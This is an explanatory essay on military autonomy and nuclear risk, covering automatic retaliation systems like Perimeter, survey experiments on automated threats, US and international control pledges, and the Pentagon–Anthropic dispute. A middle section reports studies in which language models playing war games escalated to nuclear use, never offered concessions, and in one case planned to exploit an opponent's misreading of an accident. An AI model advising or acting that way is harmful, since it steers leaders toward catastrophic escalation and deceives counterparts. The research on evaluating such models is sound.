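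Horowitz and Scharre considered marking autonomous craft with paint, lights or a radio signal. They compared this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. The pilot is showing real missiles, though, whereas a navy could apply a false mark. People who trusted a mark might also misunderstand it, because one craft can have several settings, and even the operators of automated weapons have misread what their own systems would do.

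A signal that a craft is out of control looks more promising. Ships already have one: a vessel that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other. Shugart wants an equivalent for uncrewed craft that have "gone rogue". An intruder could abuse it by switching on the signal over a rival's base and blaming a fault. Governments could discourage this by agreeing that anyone may remove a craft that shows the signal, so that an intruder who faked a fault might lose its drone. The United States might dislike this rule, because it would entitle China to pick up an American glider that surfaced with a dead radio and its distress light on, and to give the same explanation that Beijing gave in 2016.

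## Automatic retaliation and AI advisers in nuclear crises

Losing a glider or patrol drone hardly weakens a state's defences, but losing a radar is more serious because the network that tracks conventionally armed aircraft and missiles may also have to warn of nuclear-armed ones.

### Shared sensors and command posts

A state's conventional and nuclear forces are entangled when they depend on the same sensors, command posts or launchers. An enemy that attacks these to win a conventional battle also damages the nuclear force, whether or not it means to. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND study by Barrett, applies Posen's account of inadvertent escalation to such attacks. The danger is greatest when the state relies on launch on warning, which means firing its missiles before the enemy's arrive. If such a state can no longer see an attack coming, its leaders may conclude that they must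 use their missiles or lose them.

In Barrett's example, a Norwegian naval vessel hits a Russian one in Arctic fog, near a disputed oil field. Both sides send more ships, some of which exchange fire. Days later, Ukraine's government collapses for unrelated reasons, and NATO and Russian troops who have entered the country begin to fight. NATO aircraft bomb Russian command posts to help their own troops. Moscow thinks NATO is trying to take away its option of using short-range nuclear weapons, and responds with a nuclear weapon.

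Drones have already attacked equipment of this kind. India used them against Pakistani radars in May 2025. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that gives early warning of ballistic missiles, and in June 2025 they hit long-range bombers at several Russian air bases. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons either time. That is somewhat reassuring, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had no reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. It might well have feared one if the drones had been American.

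Warning times were short even with every sensor working. In a 1992 interview published in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the timeline. Satellites would detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but Soviet commanders would not treat the attack as confirmed until radar picked it up, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and preparing the missiles took about 60 seconds. If the leaders took ten minutes to decide, they would have had less than three minutes to spare.

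A missile launched from nearby, or one that flies too low for radar to detect until late, would use up that margin. A conventional attack on the radars would have a similar effect. Leaders would then have to act on the satellites' report without a second sensor to check it against, or wait for explosions.

The United States is also connecting its nuclear and conventional command systems more closely. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), the Pentagon's plan for a joint command network, in which AI would help analyse incoming information, includes integrating nuclear command and communications. Such a network might give a president a clearer picture, but an enemy that wanted only to slow down American ships and aircraft would have a reason to attack it.

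### Perimeter

Both superpowers worried during the Cold War that a surprise attack would kill their leaders before anyone could order retaliation. In response, American presidents authorised some senior officers in advance to order a nuclear response. According to the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair (2014), Soviet leaders distrusted such delegation and chose to automate retaliation instead. They called their system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand.

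Two decades earlier, in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), he had described how it worked, drawing on interviews with Russians who designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and it switches the system on.
2. Instruments check whether the station has lost contact with the General Staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
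3. If both have happened, the equipment puts together a launch order and transmits it to special command rockets up to 600 miles (nearly 1,000 km) away.
4. The command rockets launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order. The missiles then fire without any action by their local crews.

The Soviet Union rehearsed a launch by command rocket on 13 November 1984. The rocket passed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off and flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

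People clearly controlled activation. Korobushin said the system was normally off and that staff would activate it only during a crisis. Accounts differ on the human role after activation. Blair mentions a small team at the radio station that carried out "certain mechanical procedures", while Korobushin said nobody needed to push a button. In *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, told ABC News that the officers in the bunker were a "human firewall" and that the system "wasn't fully automatic".

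The accounts may describe different versions of Perimeter, or they may describe the same bunker, since an officer with only mechanical steps to perform can still refuse. In that case, whether Perimeter kept a person in the loop would depend on whether officers drilled to obey, cut off from Moscow and with evidence of nuclear explosions around them, would have stopped to think. Even if they had, they would have had no better information than the instruments gave them.

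Hoffman said that Dead Hand was meant to take pressure off ageing leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. The best argument for an automatic system is that it might make a mistaken launch less likely in this way. However, Barrett treats a false signal to Dead Hand as one of the three main routes to an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. A nuclear accident on Russian soil during a crisis, together with a communications failure, might be enough to cause one.

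Russia may still have the Perimeter system. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a post on a blog about the Russian military, translates a report by the news agency Interfax that the system had been modernised.

### Why a machine's threat might be more believable

A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. Schelling's answer was brinkmanship, and automation takes it further. If a computer will launch the missiles when the rival crosses a line, the threat no longer depends on the leader's willingness to carry it out.

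Suppose a government gains V if it crosses the line and nothing happens, and loses L if the other side carries out its threat. If p is the probability that it does, crossing is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × V > p × L, which means when p < V ÷ (V + L)

If the loss is nine times the gain, the government should cross only when p is below 10%. The threat will therefore stop it if it puts the chance of retaliation at 15%, but not at 5%. Automation can deter the government without making retaliation certain, as long as it raises p above the 10% threshold.

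Automatic retaliation can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not have frightened anyone into backing down. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it when an American general launches an attack.

### Experiments with an automated threat

A government could also use an automatic system to protect a conquest. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) ask what NATO would do if Russia invaded Estonia and let a computer decide on a nuclear response to any NATO intervention. They had tested the idea in three survey experiments, which they reported in January in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

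The respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin would order the launch himself. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detected a NATO missile or strike aircraft on its way. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the orders.

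| | Who answered | Belief that Russia would use a nuclear weapon | Willingness to cross Putin's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, September 2023 | 800 members of the British public, each reading one version | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation: 20% strongly opposed crossing, against 10.9% |
| Second survey, February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public, each reading one version | Higher with automation | Lower, but the difference could be chance |
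| Third survey, October 2024 | 117 Members of Parliament, each reading both versions | The same, about 39% | About nine points lower with automation |

Respondents to the first survey were told that "a computer – rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this phrase from the later two surveys because a real system might include a way to override it. The effect on the public's belief in the threat persisted without the phrase. Their August article puts it at more than 13 points, slightly higher than in the first survey.

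The MPs were no more likely to believe the automated threat, yet they gave way to it more often, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when the decision belonged to a machine nobody could reason with. The MPs may have thought voters would more readily accept a retreat from an unprecedented threat. The study's design may also have produced the effect, since each MP saw both versions and could easily guess what the researchers were comparing. The study included only 117 MPs, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

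Even in the first survey, between 42% and 47% of the public supported crossing the line. Automation made the threat more effective but not overwhelming. Estonia's NATO membership may have made some respondents more resolute.

The surveys also assumed that the machine was on, which is the question a real government would find hardest to settle. A state could bluff about this as easily as about the drone settings that Altmann and Sauer described, since no government would hand over the code of its launch system. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can work even if the other side only thinks it might be real, but that is also true of a threat made by a human.

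Something like this kind of bluff took place in the summer of 2025, when Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to Dead Hand while trading insults with President Trump. Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025) reports that Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions". Medvedev made no demand, so the episode was a poor test of coercion, but his remark did not make Washington more cautious.

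### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles after its satellites detected reflected sunlight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and did not report it to his superiors as an attack. He later explained that he would have expected a real American attack to involve far more missiles than the handful on his screen. A computer set to fire at the first warning would have launched in response to the false alarm.

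Petrov may have mattered less than his reputation as the man who saved the world suggests. If Korobushin described the procedure accurately, Soviet commanders would have waited for radar to confirm the satellite warning, and radar would have shown nothing. Perimeter would not have fired either, because it needed evidence of explosions. The automatic system in the surveys would launch on early warning alone, which makes it much more dangerous than Perimeter in a false alarm.

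Designers could make an automatic retaliation system wait for two kinds of sensor to agree. Barrett notes that this does not catch errors that arise outside the sensors. In 1979 somebody played a training tape on the computers of the North American air defence command, and the computers showed a large Soviet attack. The following year a faulty chip caused the same command's systems to show another false attack. In both cases the satellites and radars were working properly.

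Barrett's four well-known false alarms took place between 1979 and 1995, two on the American side and two on the Soviet or Russian side. Two in 17 years is one every 102 months for each country. If each would have set off an automatic launch, a state that switched its system on for a month-long crisis would have run roughly a 1% risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A better system would have ignored some of these alarms, but there may have been others that the public never heard about. Barrett points out that a crisis also raises the risk, because staff may still be checking a minor alarm when leaders run out of time to decide.

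Keeping an officer in the chain does not remove this danger. Schwartz and Horowitz warn of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's conclusion without checking it. Petrov had good reason to doubt a satellite system that was new and unreliable. An officer whose system had been right for twenty years might just report what it showed.

### Language models as national leaders

Most nuclear-armed states say that people will keep control of nuclear launches, but a leader who decides alone may still rely on an assessment that an AI system wrote. Researchers have begun to test what language models would recommend. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues let five models run invented countries and saw sudden escalation, in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year Lamparth and colleagues had models play a US–China war game that 214 experts had also played, and found that the models could be more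 aggressive.

Newer models played much longer games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. The players were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of the 21 games, two players led opposing nuclear-armed powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. There was a small chance that the game would replace a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

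| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | One, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Two, both through the accident rule |

In 95% of the games, both sides at least made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels. The press made the results sound even worse. AI Frontiers repeated the claim that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time. The table's figures for actual nuclear use are still alarming, although accidents may account for some of them too.

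Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than anything else. In scenarios without one, it signalled and acted with restraint, used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other models. In scenarios with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75% of its games against the others. Opponents that had learned to expect caution did not adjust. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to act on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not fully explain the change.

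The threats rarely worked as deterrents. After one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

An adviser that never suggested a concession would be dangerous in a grey-zone dispute, where a government may need to give up a patrol route or return a captured drone. But Payne's game gave the models little reason to concede, because it ended with a winner and a loser. A real government can give way over a reef and stay in power. If Payne had scored the models on how many of their people survived, they might have been more likely to concede.

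Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and some players looked for a way to benefit from their own accidents. After one, Gemini reasoned that its opponent now overestimated its recklessness, and planned to use that impression to secure its territory. By contrast, India told Pakistan in 2022 that its missile launch had been a mistake.

### Asking the same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked AI models for advice instead of having them play a game. The researchers, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, then put every question to eight American and Chinese models five times, producing about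 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model chose one of five options: no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM, and almost all of these answers were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

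This looks incompatible with Payne's results, even though both studies included GPT-5.2. Part of the difference comes from the number of chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a player had an independent 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, its chance of using one at least once in 16 turns would be 1 − 0.98^16, or about 28%. The rest of the difference probably comes from the opponent, since a player whose rival has just threatened or used nuclear weapons faces a harder choice than one reading a new scenario.

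The advice also varied by country. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of the advice to North Korea and 10% of the advice to the United States. The difference need not be prejudice, because some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers to China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

The benchmark's most useful finding for a government is how often a model's answers to the same question differed. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. More consistent models were not necessarily safer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent advice on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

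### What governments can learn from the simulations

Neither study shows whether AI advice would make a nuclear war more likely. Neither put human players in the same situations, so nobody knows whether generals and diplomats would have threatened nuclear use less often. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with experts, but their game had no nuclear options. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, whereas a leader can ignore an adviser or ask for alternatives. In the benchmark, models had to pick from a list. When the researchers let them reject every option in a sample of the escalation questions, the models did so 19% of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions.

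The models also recognised the exercise as a simulation in which nobody would die, and some may have responded as if the aim were to win a game or illustrate a theory of strategy. Their developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. A defence ministry would add its own instructions and secret intelligence, so its system could give quite different advice from the public version of the same model.

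The simulations are better at showing how a safety test can mislead. An official who tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended scenarios would have thought it almost too timid, but it was not timid when a deadline approached. Ministries could avoid this mistake by testing the system they plan to use, with and without deadlines, and by giving the same scenarios to their own officials. Running each question several times would also help, though staff would have to decide what to tell the president if the system recommended a protest three times and a nuclear threat twice.

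## Promises to keep humans in control of weapons

Governments have responded to worries about automated weapons mostly by promising that people will stay in control of them. Several of these promises don't cover the kinds of encounter that happen most often between rivals. The most detailed promise is US Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023.

### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

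The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon and what kind of target it may attack, then leave the choice of individual targets to software.

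The directive classifies weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though its software may track them and steer the final approach. The operator may select a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole type of aircraft. By this test, the interceptor drones in Poland are semi-autonomous and India's Harpy is autonomous. The directive calls an autonomous weapon that a person can stop "operator-supervised". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates operator-supervised weapons with having a person on the loop, and semi-autonomous weapons with having a person in the loop.

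Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that it will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or get an operator's input.

Most of the craft in recent grey-zone incidents would not need this review. The directive does not cover unarmed craft, such as a patrol drone that flies itself along a rival's coast. It also does not cover cyber weapons, although automated cyberattacks may leave people the least time to intervene. Supervised systems that protect bases and crewed ships from sudden or massed attack, such as the Phalanx gun, need no senior approval. Neither do supervised systems that protect uncrewed craft, so an American ship with nobody aboard could fire automatically at approaching drones as long as an operator somewhere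 could stop it.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in AGORA.

It is hard to tell how much the review restrains anyone. Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had needed it by 2019, and that the 2023 rewrite added no major new limits. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon discloses little about which weapons have gone through it since. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the rewrite for keeping the ambiguous wording about judgment. Some vagueness is probably unavoidable, since a rule that suited a gun firing at missiles would be far too loose for a drone hunting vehicles near a town. But the Pentagon itself decides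 what level of judgment is appropriate, and it does not disclose most of those decisions.

### Changes in 2026

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to speed up its use of AI. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), a January memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. The memo probably did not change the directive, because reports from June still describe the requirement as in force.

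Bloomberg obtained a revision of the Pentagon's targeting doctrine that the military had approved in April without announcing it, as reported in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a person starting each action and anticipates systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It also warns against relying on AI without oversight. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This promise is narrower than it first seems, because the department also decides which decisions are critical.

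On 5 June President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and required annual reviews after that. No revised version seems to have appeared publicly by early December. The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command, but it does not mention human judgment. A fully autonomous weapon could meet that standard, since an officer would have ordered its launch. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", which describes a person on the loop.

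Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon in a letter how it would stop adversaries from manipulating autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, and whether they might use such incidents to make the United States lose access to allied territory. This danger is specific to grey-zone rivalry. A rival that tricked an American weapon into hitting a Japanese fishing boat could seriously damage the US-Japan alliance without firing a weapon itself.

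The Pentagon has followed its existing AI guidelines unevenly. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the department's own principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after it entered service. The office that teaches the principles had filled three of its ten posts. Most of the projects had at least begun to apply the principles, and some were at an early stage, so the review shows weak supervision more than defiance.

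The US armed forces are reorganising around autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered planning for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Congress may write the judgment standard into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the weapon record how it chose its targets, and that the Pentagon keep a register of failures and near misses. The same bill urges the Pentagon to use autonomous weapons as much as it can. The House version is vaguer, and as of the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would survive.

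### The nuclear pledges

The pledges on nuclear weapons are firmer, and more governments have made them. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. China moved closer to this position on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

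The American wording covers more than the Lima statement with China. "Informing" a decision includes reading early-warning sensors and preparing advice, so the American promise applies at least partly to the kind of software researchers tested in the nuclear simulations. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so a leader who approved a launch because a faulty program reported an attack would not have broken it.

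The other five nuclear-armed states, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, joined neither statement. This does not mean that they plan to automate a nuclear launch, though Russia may still have Perimeter, a Soviet-era semi-automatic launch system.

A change of government can also weaken such a pledge. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) notes that the Biden administration repeated the nuclear promise in October 2024, in rules for AI in national security. Trump's June memorandum rescinded the Biden memorandum behind those rules, along with its "associated guidance", which seems to include them. Nothing suggests that he wants machines to launch missiles, and Congress had adopted a similar principle in law in December 2024. The Senate bill would go further by prohibiting the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would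 not stop the military from using AI to choose the targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a set of voluntary principles that Washington launched in 2023. The February text included a principle that states should keep people in control of nuclear decisions, but this was lost during diplomacy and does not appear in the version that Washington opened for endorsement that November. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but not China or Russia. Its principles include testing, training and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but nobody checks whether the signatories comply.

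Even a government that honours all these promises could cause a nuclear crisis. Suppose planning software proposes attacks on an enemy's command posts during a conventional battle, but lacks the information that one of them also serves the nuclear forces. An officer approves the list in good faith. A person has approved the attack and no machine has taken part in a nuclear decision, but the enemy may think that a first strike has begun. As part of its remedy, the Arms Control Association wants nuclear powers to physically separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other.

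### What Trump and Xi agreed

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel would be useful in the minutes after an autonomous craft did something its owners did not intend, but only if someone answered. India's head of operations was unavailable when his Pakistani counterpart first rang the hotline in May 2025.

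The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the American account on television, which The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

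If the agreement requires people to take part in every military decision, it rules out weapons that select their own targets, and perhaps the automatic guns that both navies already have. If it covers only major operations, it rules out almost nothing that either military does today. A drone firing on another drone near the Spratlys would hardly be a major military operation, so the agreement might not apply to the clashes most likely to occur.

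The Chinese account is more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That remark does not mention weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

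An unwritten understanding can still influence officials who know that their leader cares about it. But an officer on a Chinese or American ship needs to know which decisions must stay with a person, and he cannot learn that from a treasury secretary's recollection. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without such limits commanders may come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war.

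### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

Before the treaty's review conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua listed Ukraine among the countries that supported or could accept a binding protocol, although Ukraine has more reason than most countries to want weapons that work under jamming.

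Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The delegates finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. They gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee, where no state has a veto, had supported a call for negotiations. The Geneva talks require consensus, so their result reflects that rule as much as the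 balance of opinion.

The delegates will also have to agree on what they are regulating. A landmine selects its victim without human approval, as Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations points out in Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026). France insists on a person in the decision-making loop, whereas the United States speaks of appropriate judgment. The talks are mainly about the laws of war, meaning whether a weapon can tell a soldier from a civilian, and the Arms Control Association complains that the risk of escalation between nuclear powers has received much less attention. A swarm that hit only lawful targets could comply with a humanitarian treaty and still start a war if one of those targets was a mobile missile launcher.

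### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given armies a strong practical reason to loosen human control. Pilots who fly attack drones by video often lose the picture in the last few hundred metres, where trees or buildings block the signal and jammers protect the target. A fibre-optic cable trailed behind the drone avoids this problem and keeps the pilot in control. Alternatively, the pilot can mark a target and let software steer the drone the rest of the way. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need roughly one drone for every four or five it needed before.

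A person still selects the target in such an attack, so under the Pentagon's definitions the drone is semi-autonomous. Russia's V2U appears to go further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that the V2U carries a computer module built around an Nvidia chip, navigates by comparing camera pictures with stored images of the ground, and can search for and select targets by itself. The agency has an interest in alarming the countries whose parts Russia uses, and the hardware is evidence only of what the drone could do, not of how Russian crews use it. Still, a drone that can navigate and recognise vehicles without a radio link needs only a change of settings to attack without approval.

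A stray drone would be far more dangerous if it searched for targets. If it drifted into Poland, it would search there too, and a Polish army lorry looks much like a Ukrainian one. To prevent this, the Pentagon directive requires weapons to stay within the area the commander intended. But a weapon that jamming has sent off course may calculate that it is still inside that area.

The Arms Control Association wants binding rules under which any autonomous weapon that loses radio contact with its controllers shuts itself down. Such a rule would have kept a stray weapon harmless over Poland. But on a battlefield, the enemy could disable every compliant weapon with a jammer, and neither Russia nor Ukraine is likely to accept the rule while the war lasts. It is more realistic for patrols in peacetime, when most grey-zone encounters happen, because an armed craft that lost its link could go home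 without attacking anyone.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American dispute over control has been partly about who sets the limits. In January Hegseth ordered companies supplying AI to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of it. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was using on classified networks, wanted its contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

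The Pentagon refused and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for firms through which a foreign enemy might sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Human Rights Watch reports that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI quickly signed a deal accepting any lawful use. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel one by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

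The Pentagon says its AI does not strike targets autonomously, so the two sides may have disagreed little about what the military was doing at the time. The government objected to a supplier having a say in how the military uses AI. That objection is serious because a commander in a crisis cannot wait for a company to interpret its terms of service, and voters did not elect the company. But American law does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" includes them. A contract that excluded them would have been one of the few limits the Pentagon could not waive by itself.

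### Treaty, policy or speed

Supporters of a treaty argue that governments can easily change their own policies. Trump, for example, reopened the American directive with one paragraph of a memorandum. The Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and restricting the rest. Treaty supporters also argue that a common rule would remove the fear that a rival will automate first. American targeting doctrine gives that fear as a reason the United States may need completely autonomous systems.

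A treaty probably could not bind the states that matter most to nuclear stability. Some observers and former military officials have suggested leaving the consensus forum, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. Canada led a similar move after members of the same convention failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, and the separate talks produced one the following year. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not. The ban greatly reduced the use of mines in many countries, but Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left as fear of Russia grew. All five are on NATO's border with Russia, where escalation would be most dangerous.

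A government can adopt a national policy without waiting for its rivals, which avoids this problem. The policy can also be specific. The American directive distinguishes a gun that stops missiles from a drone that hunts for targets, and 128 governments would struggle to agree on that level of detail. But a national policy reassures only people who trust the government that wrote it. The Pentagon does not publish the results of its reviews, so they give Beijing no reason to feel reassured.

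Military planners have a different worry, which is that human approval may get the defender killed. A radar on a ship can see a low-flying missile only once it rises above the horizon, at a distance in kilometres of roughly

4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile at 5 metres, that is about 28 km. A missile flying at 1,000 km/h covers the distance in 100 seconds, and one flying at 3,000 km/h in about 34. If ten missiles arrive together and an officer takes five seconds to approve a shot at each, the approvals take 50 seconds. Against the slower missiles that uses half the time available. Against the faster ones, some would hit the ship before the officer had finished.

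This is a good argument for letting software fire at missiles, which the directive already allows. The argument does not easily apply to grey-zone patrols. Nobody needs to decide within 34 seconds whether to fire at a reconnaissance drone, and mistaking an airliner or a friendly aircraft for one can lead to its destruction. But a ship has the same radars and guns for both situations, and its crew has to decide in advance which situation they are in.

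### What a rival can check

Nearly all the promises are about human control, which is much harder to verify than human presence. A navy can often tell whether a ship has a crew by looking for sailors, lifeboats and a bridge with windows, or by hearing somebody answer the radio, but it cannot see whether the ship's software requires a person's approval before firing.

A weapon's behaviour gives a few clues about whether a person approved a shot, but only after the shooting has started. If a craft fires a tenth of a second after another one turns towards it, no person approved that shot, because nobody reacts so fast. A shot after ten seconds doesn't show that a person approved it, since a programmer can easily add a delay. Cutting the radio link is also inconclusive, because a drone that goes on to hit its target may have chosen it alone or may be steering towards one that an operator marked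 before the link failed.

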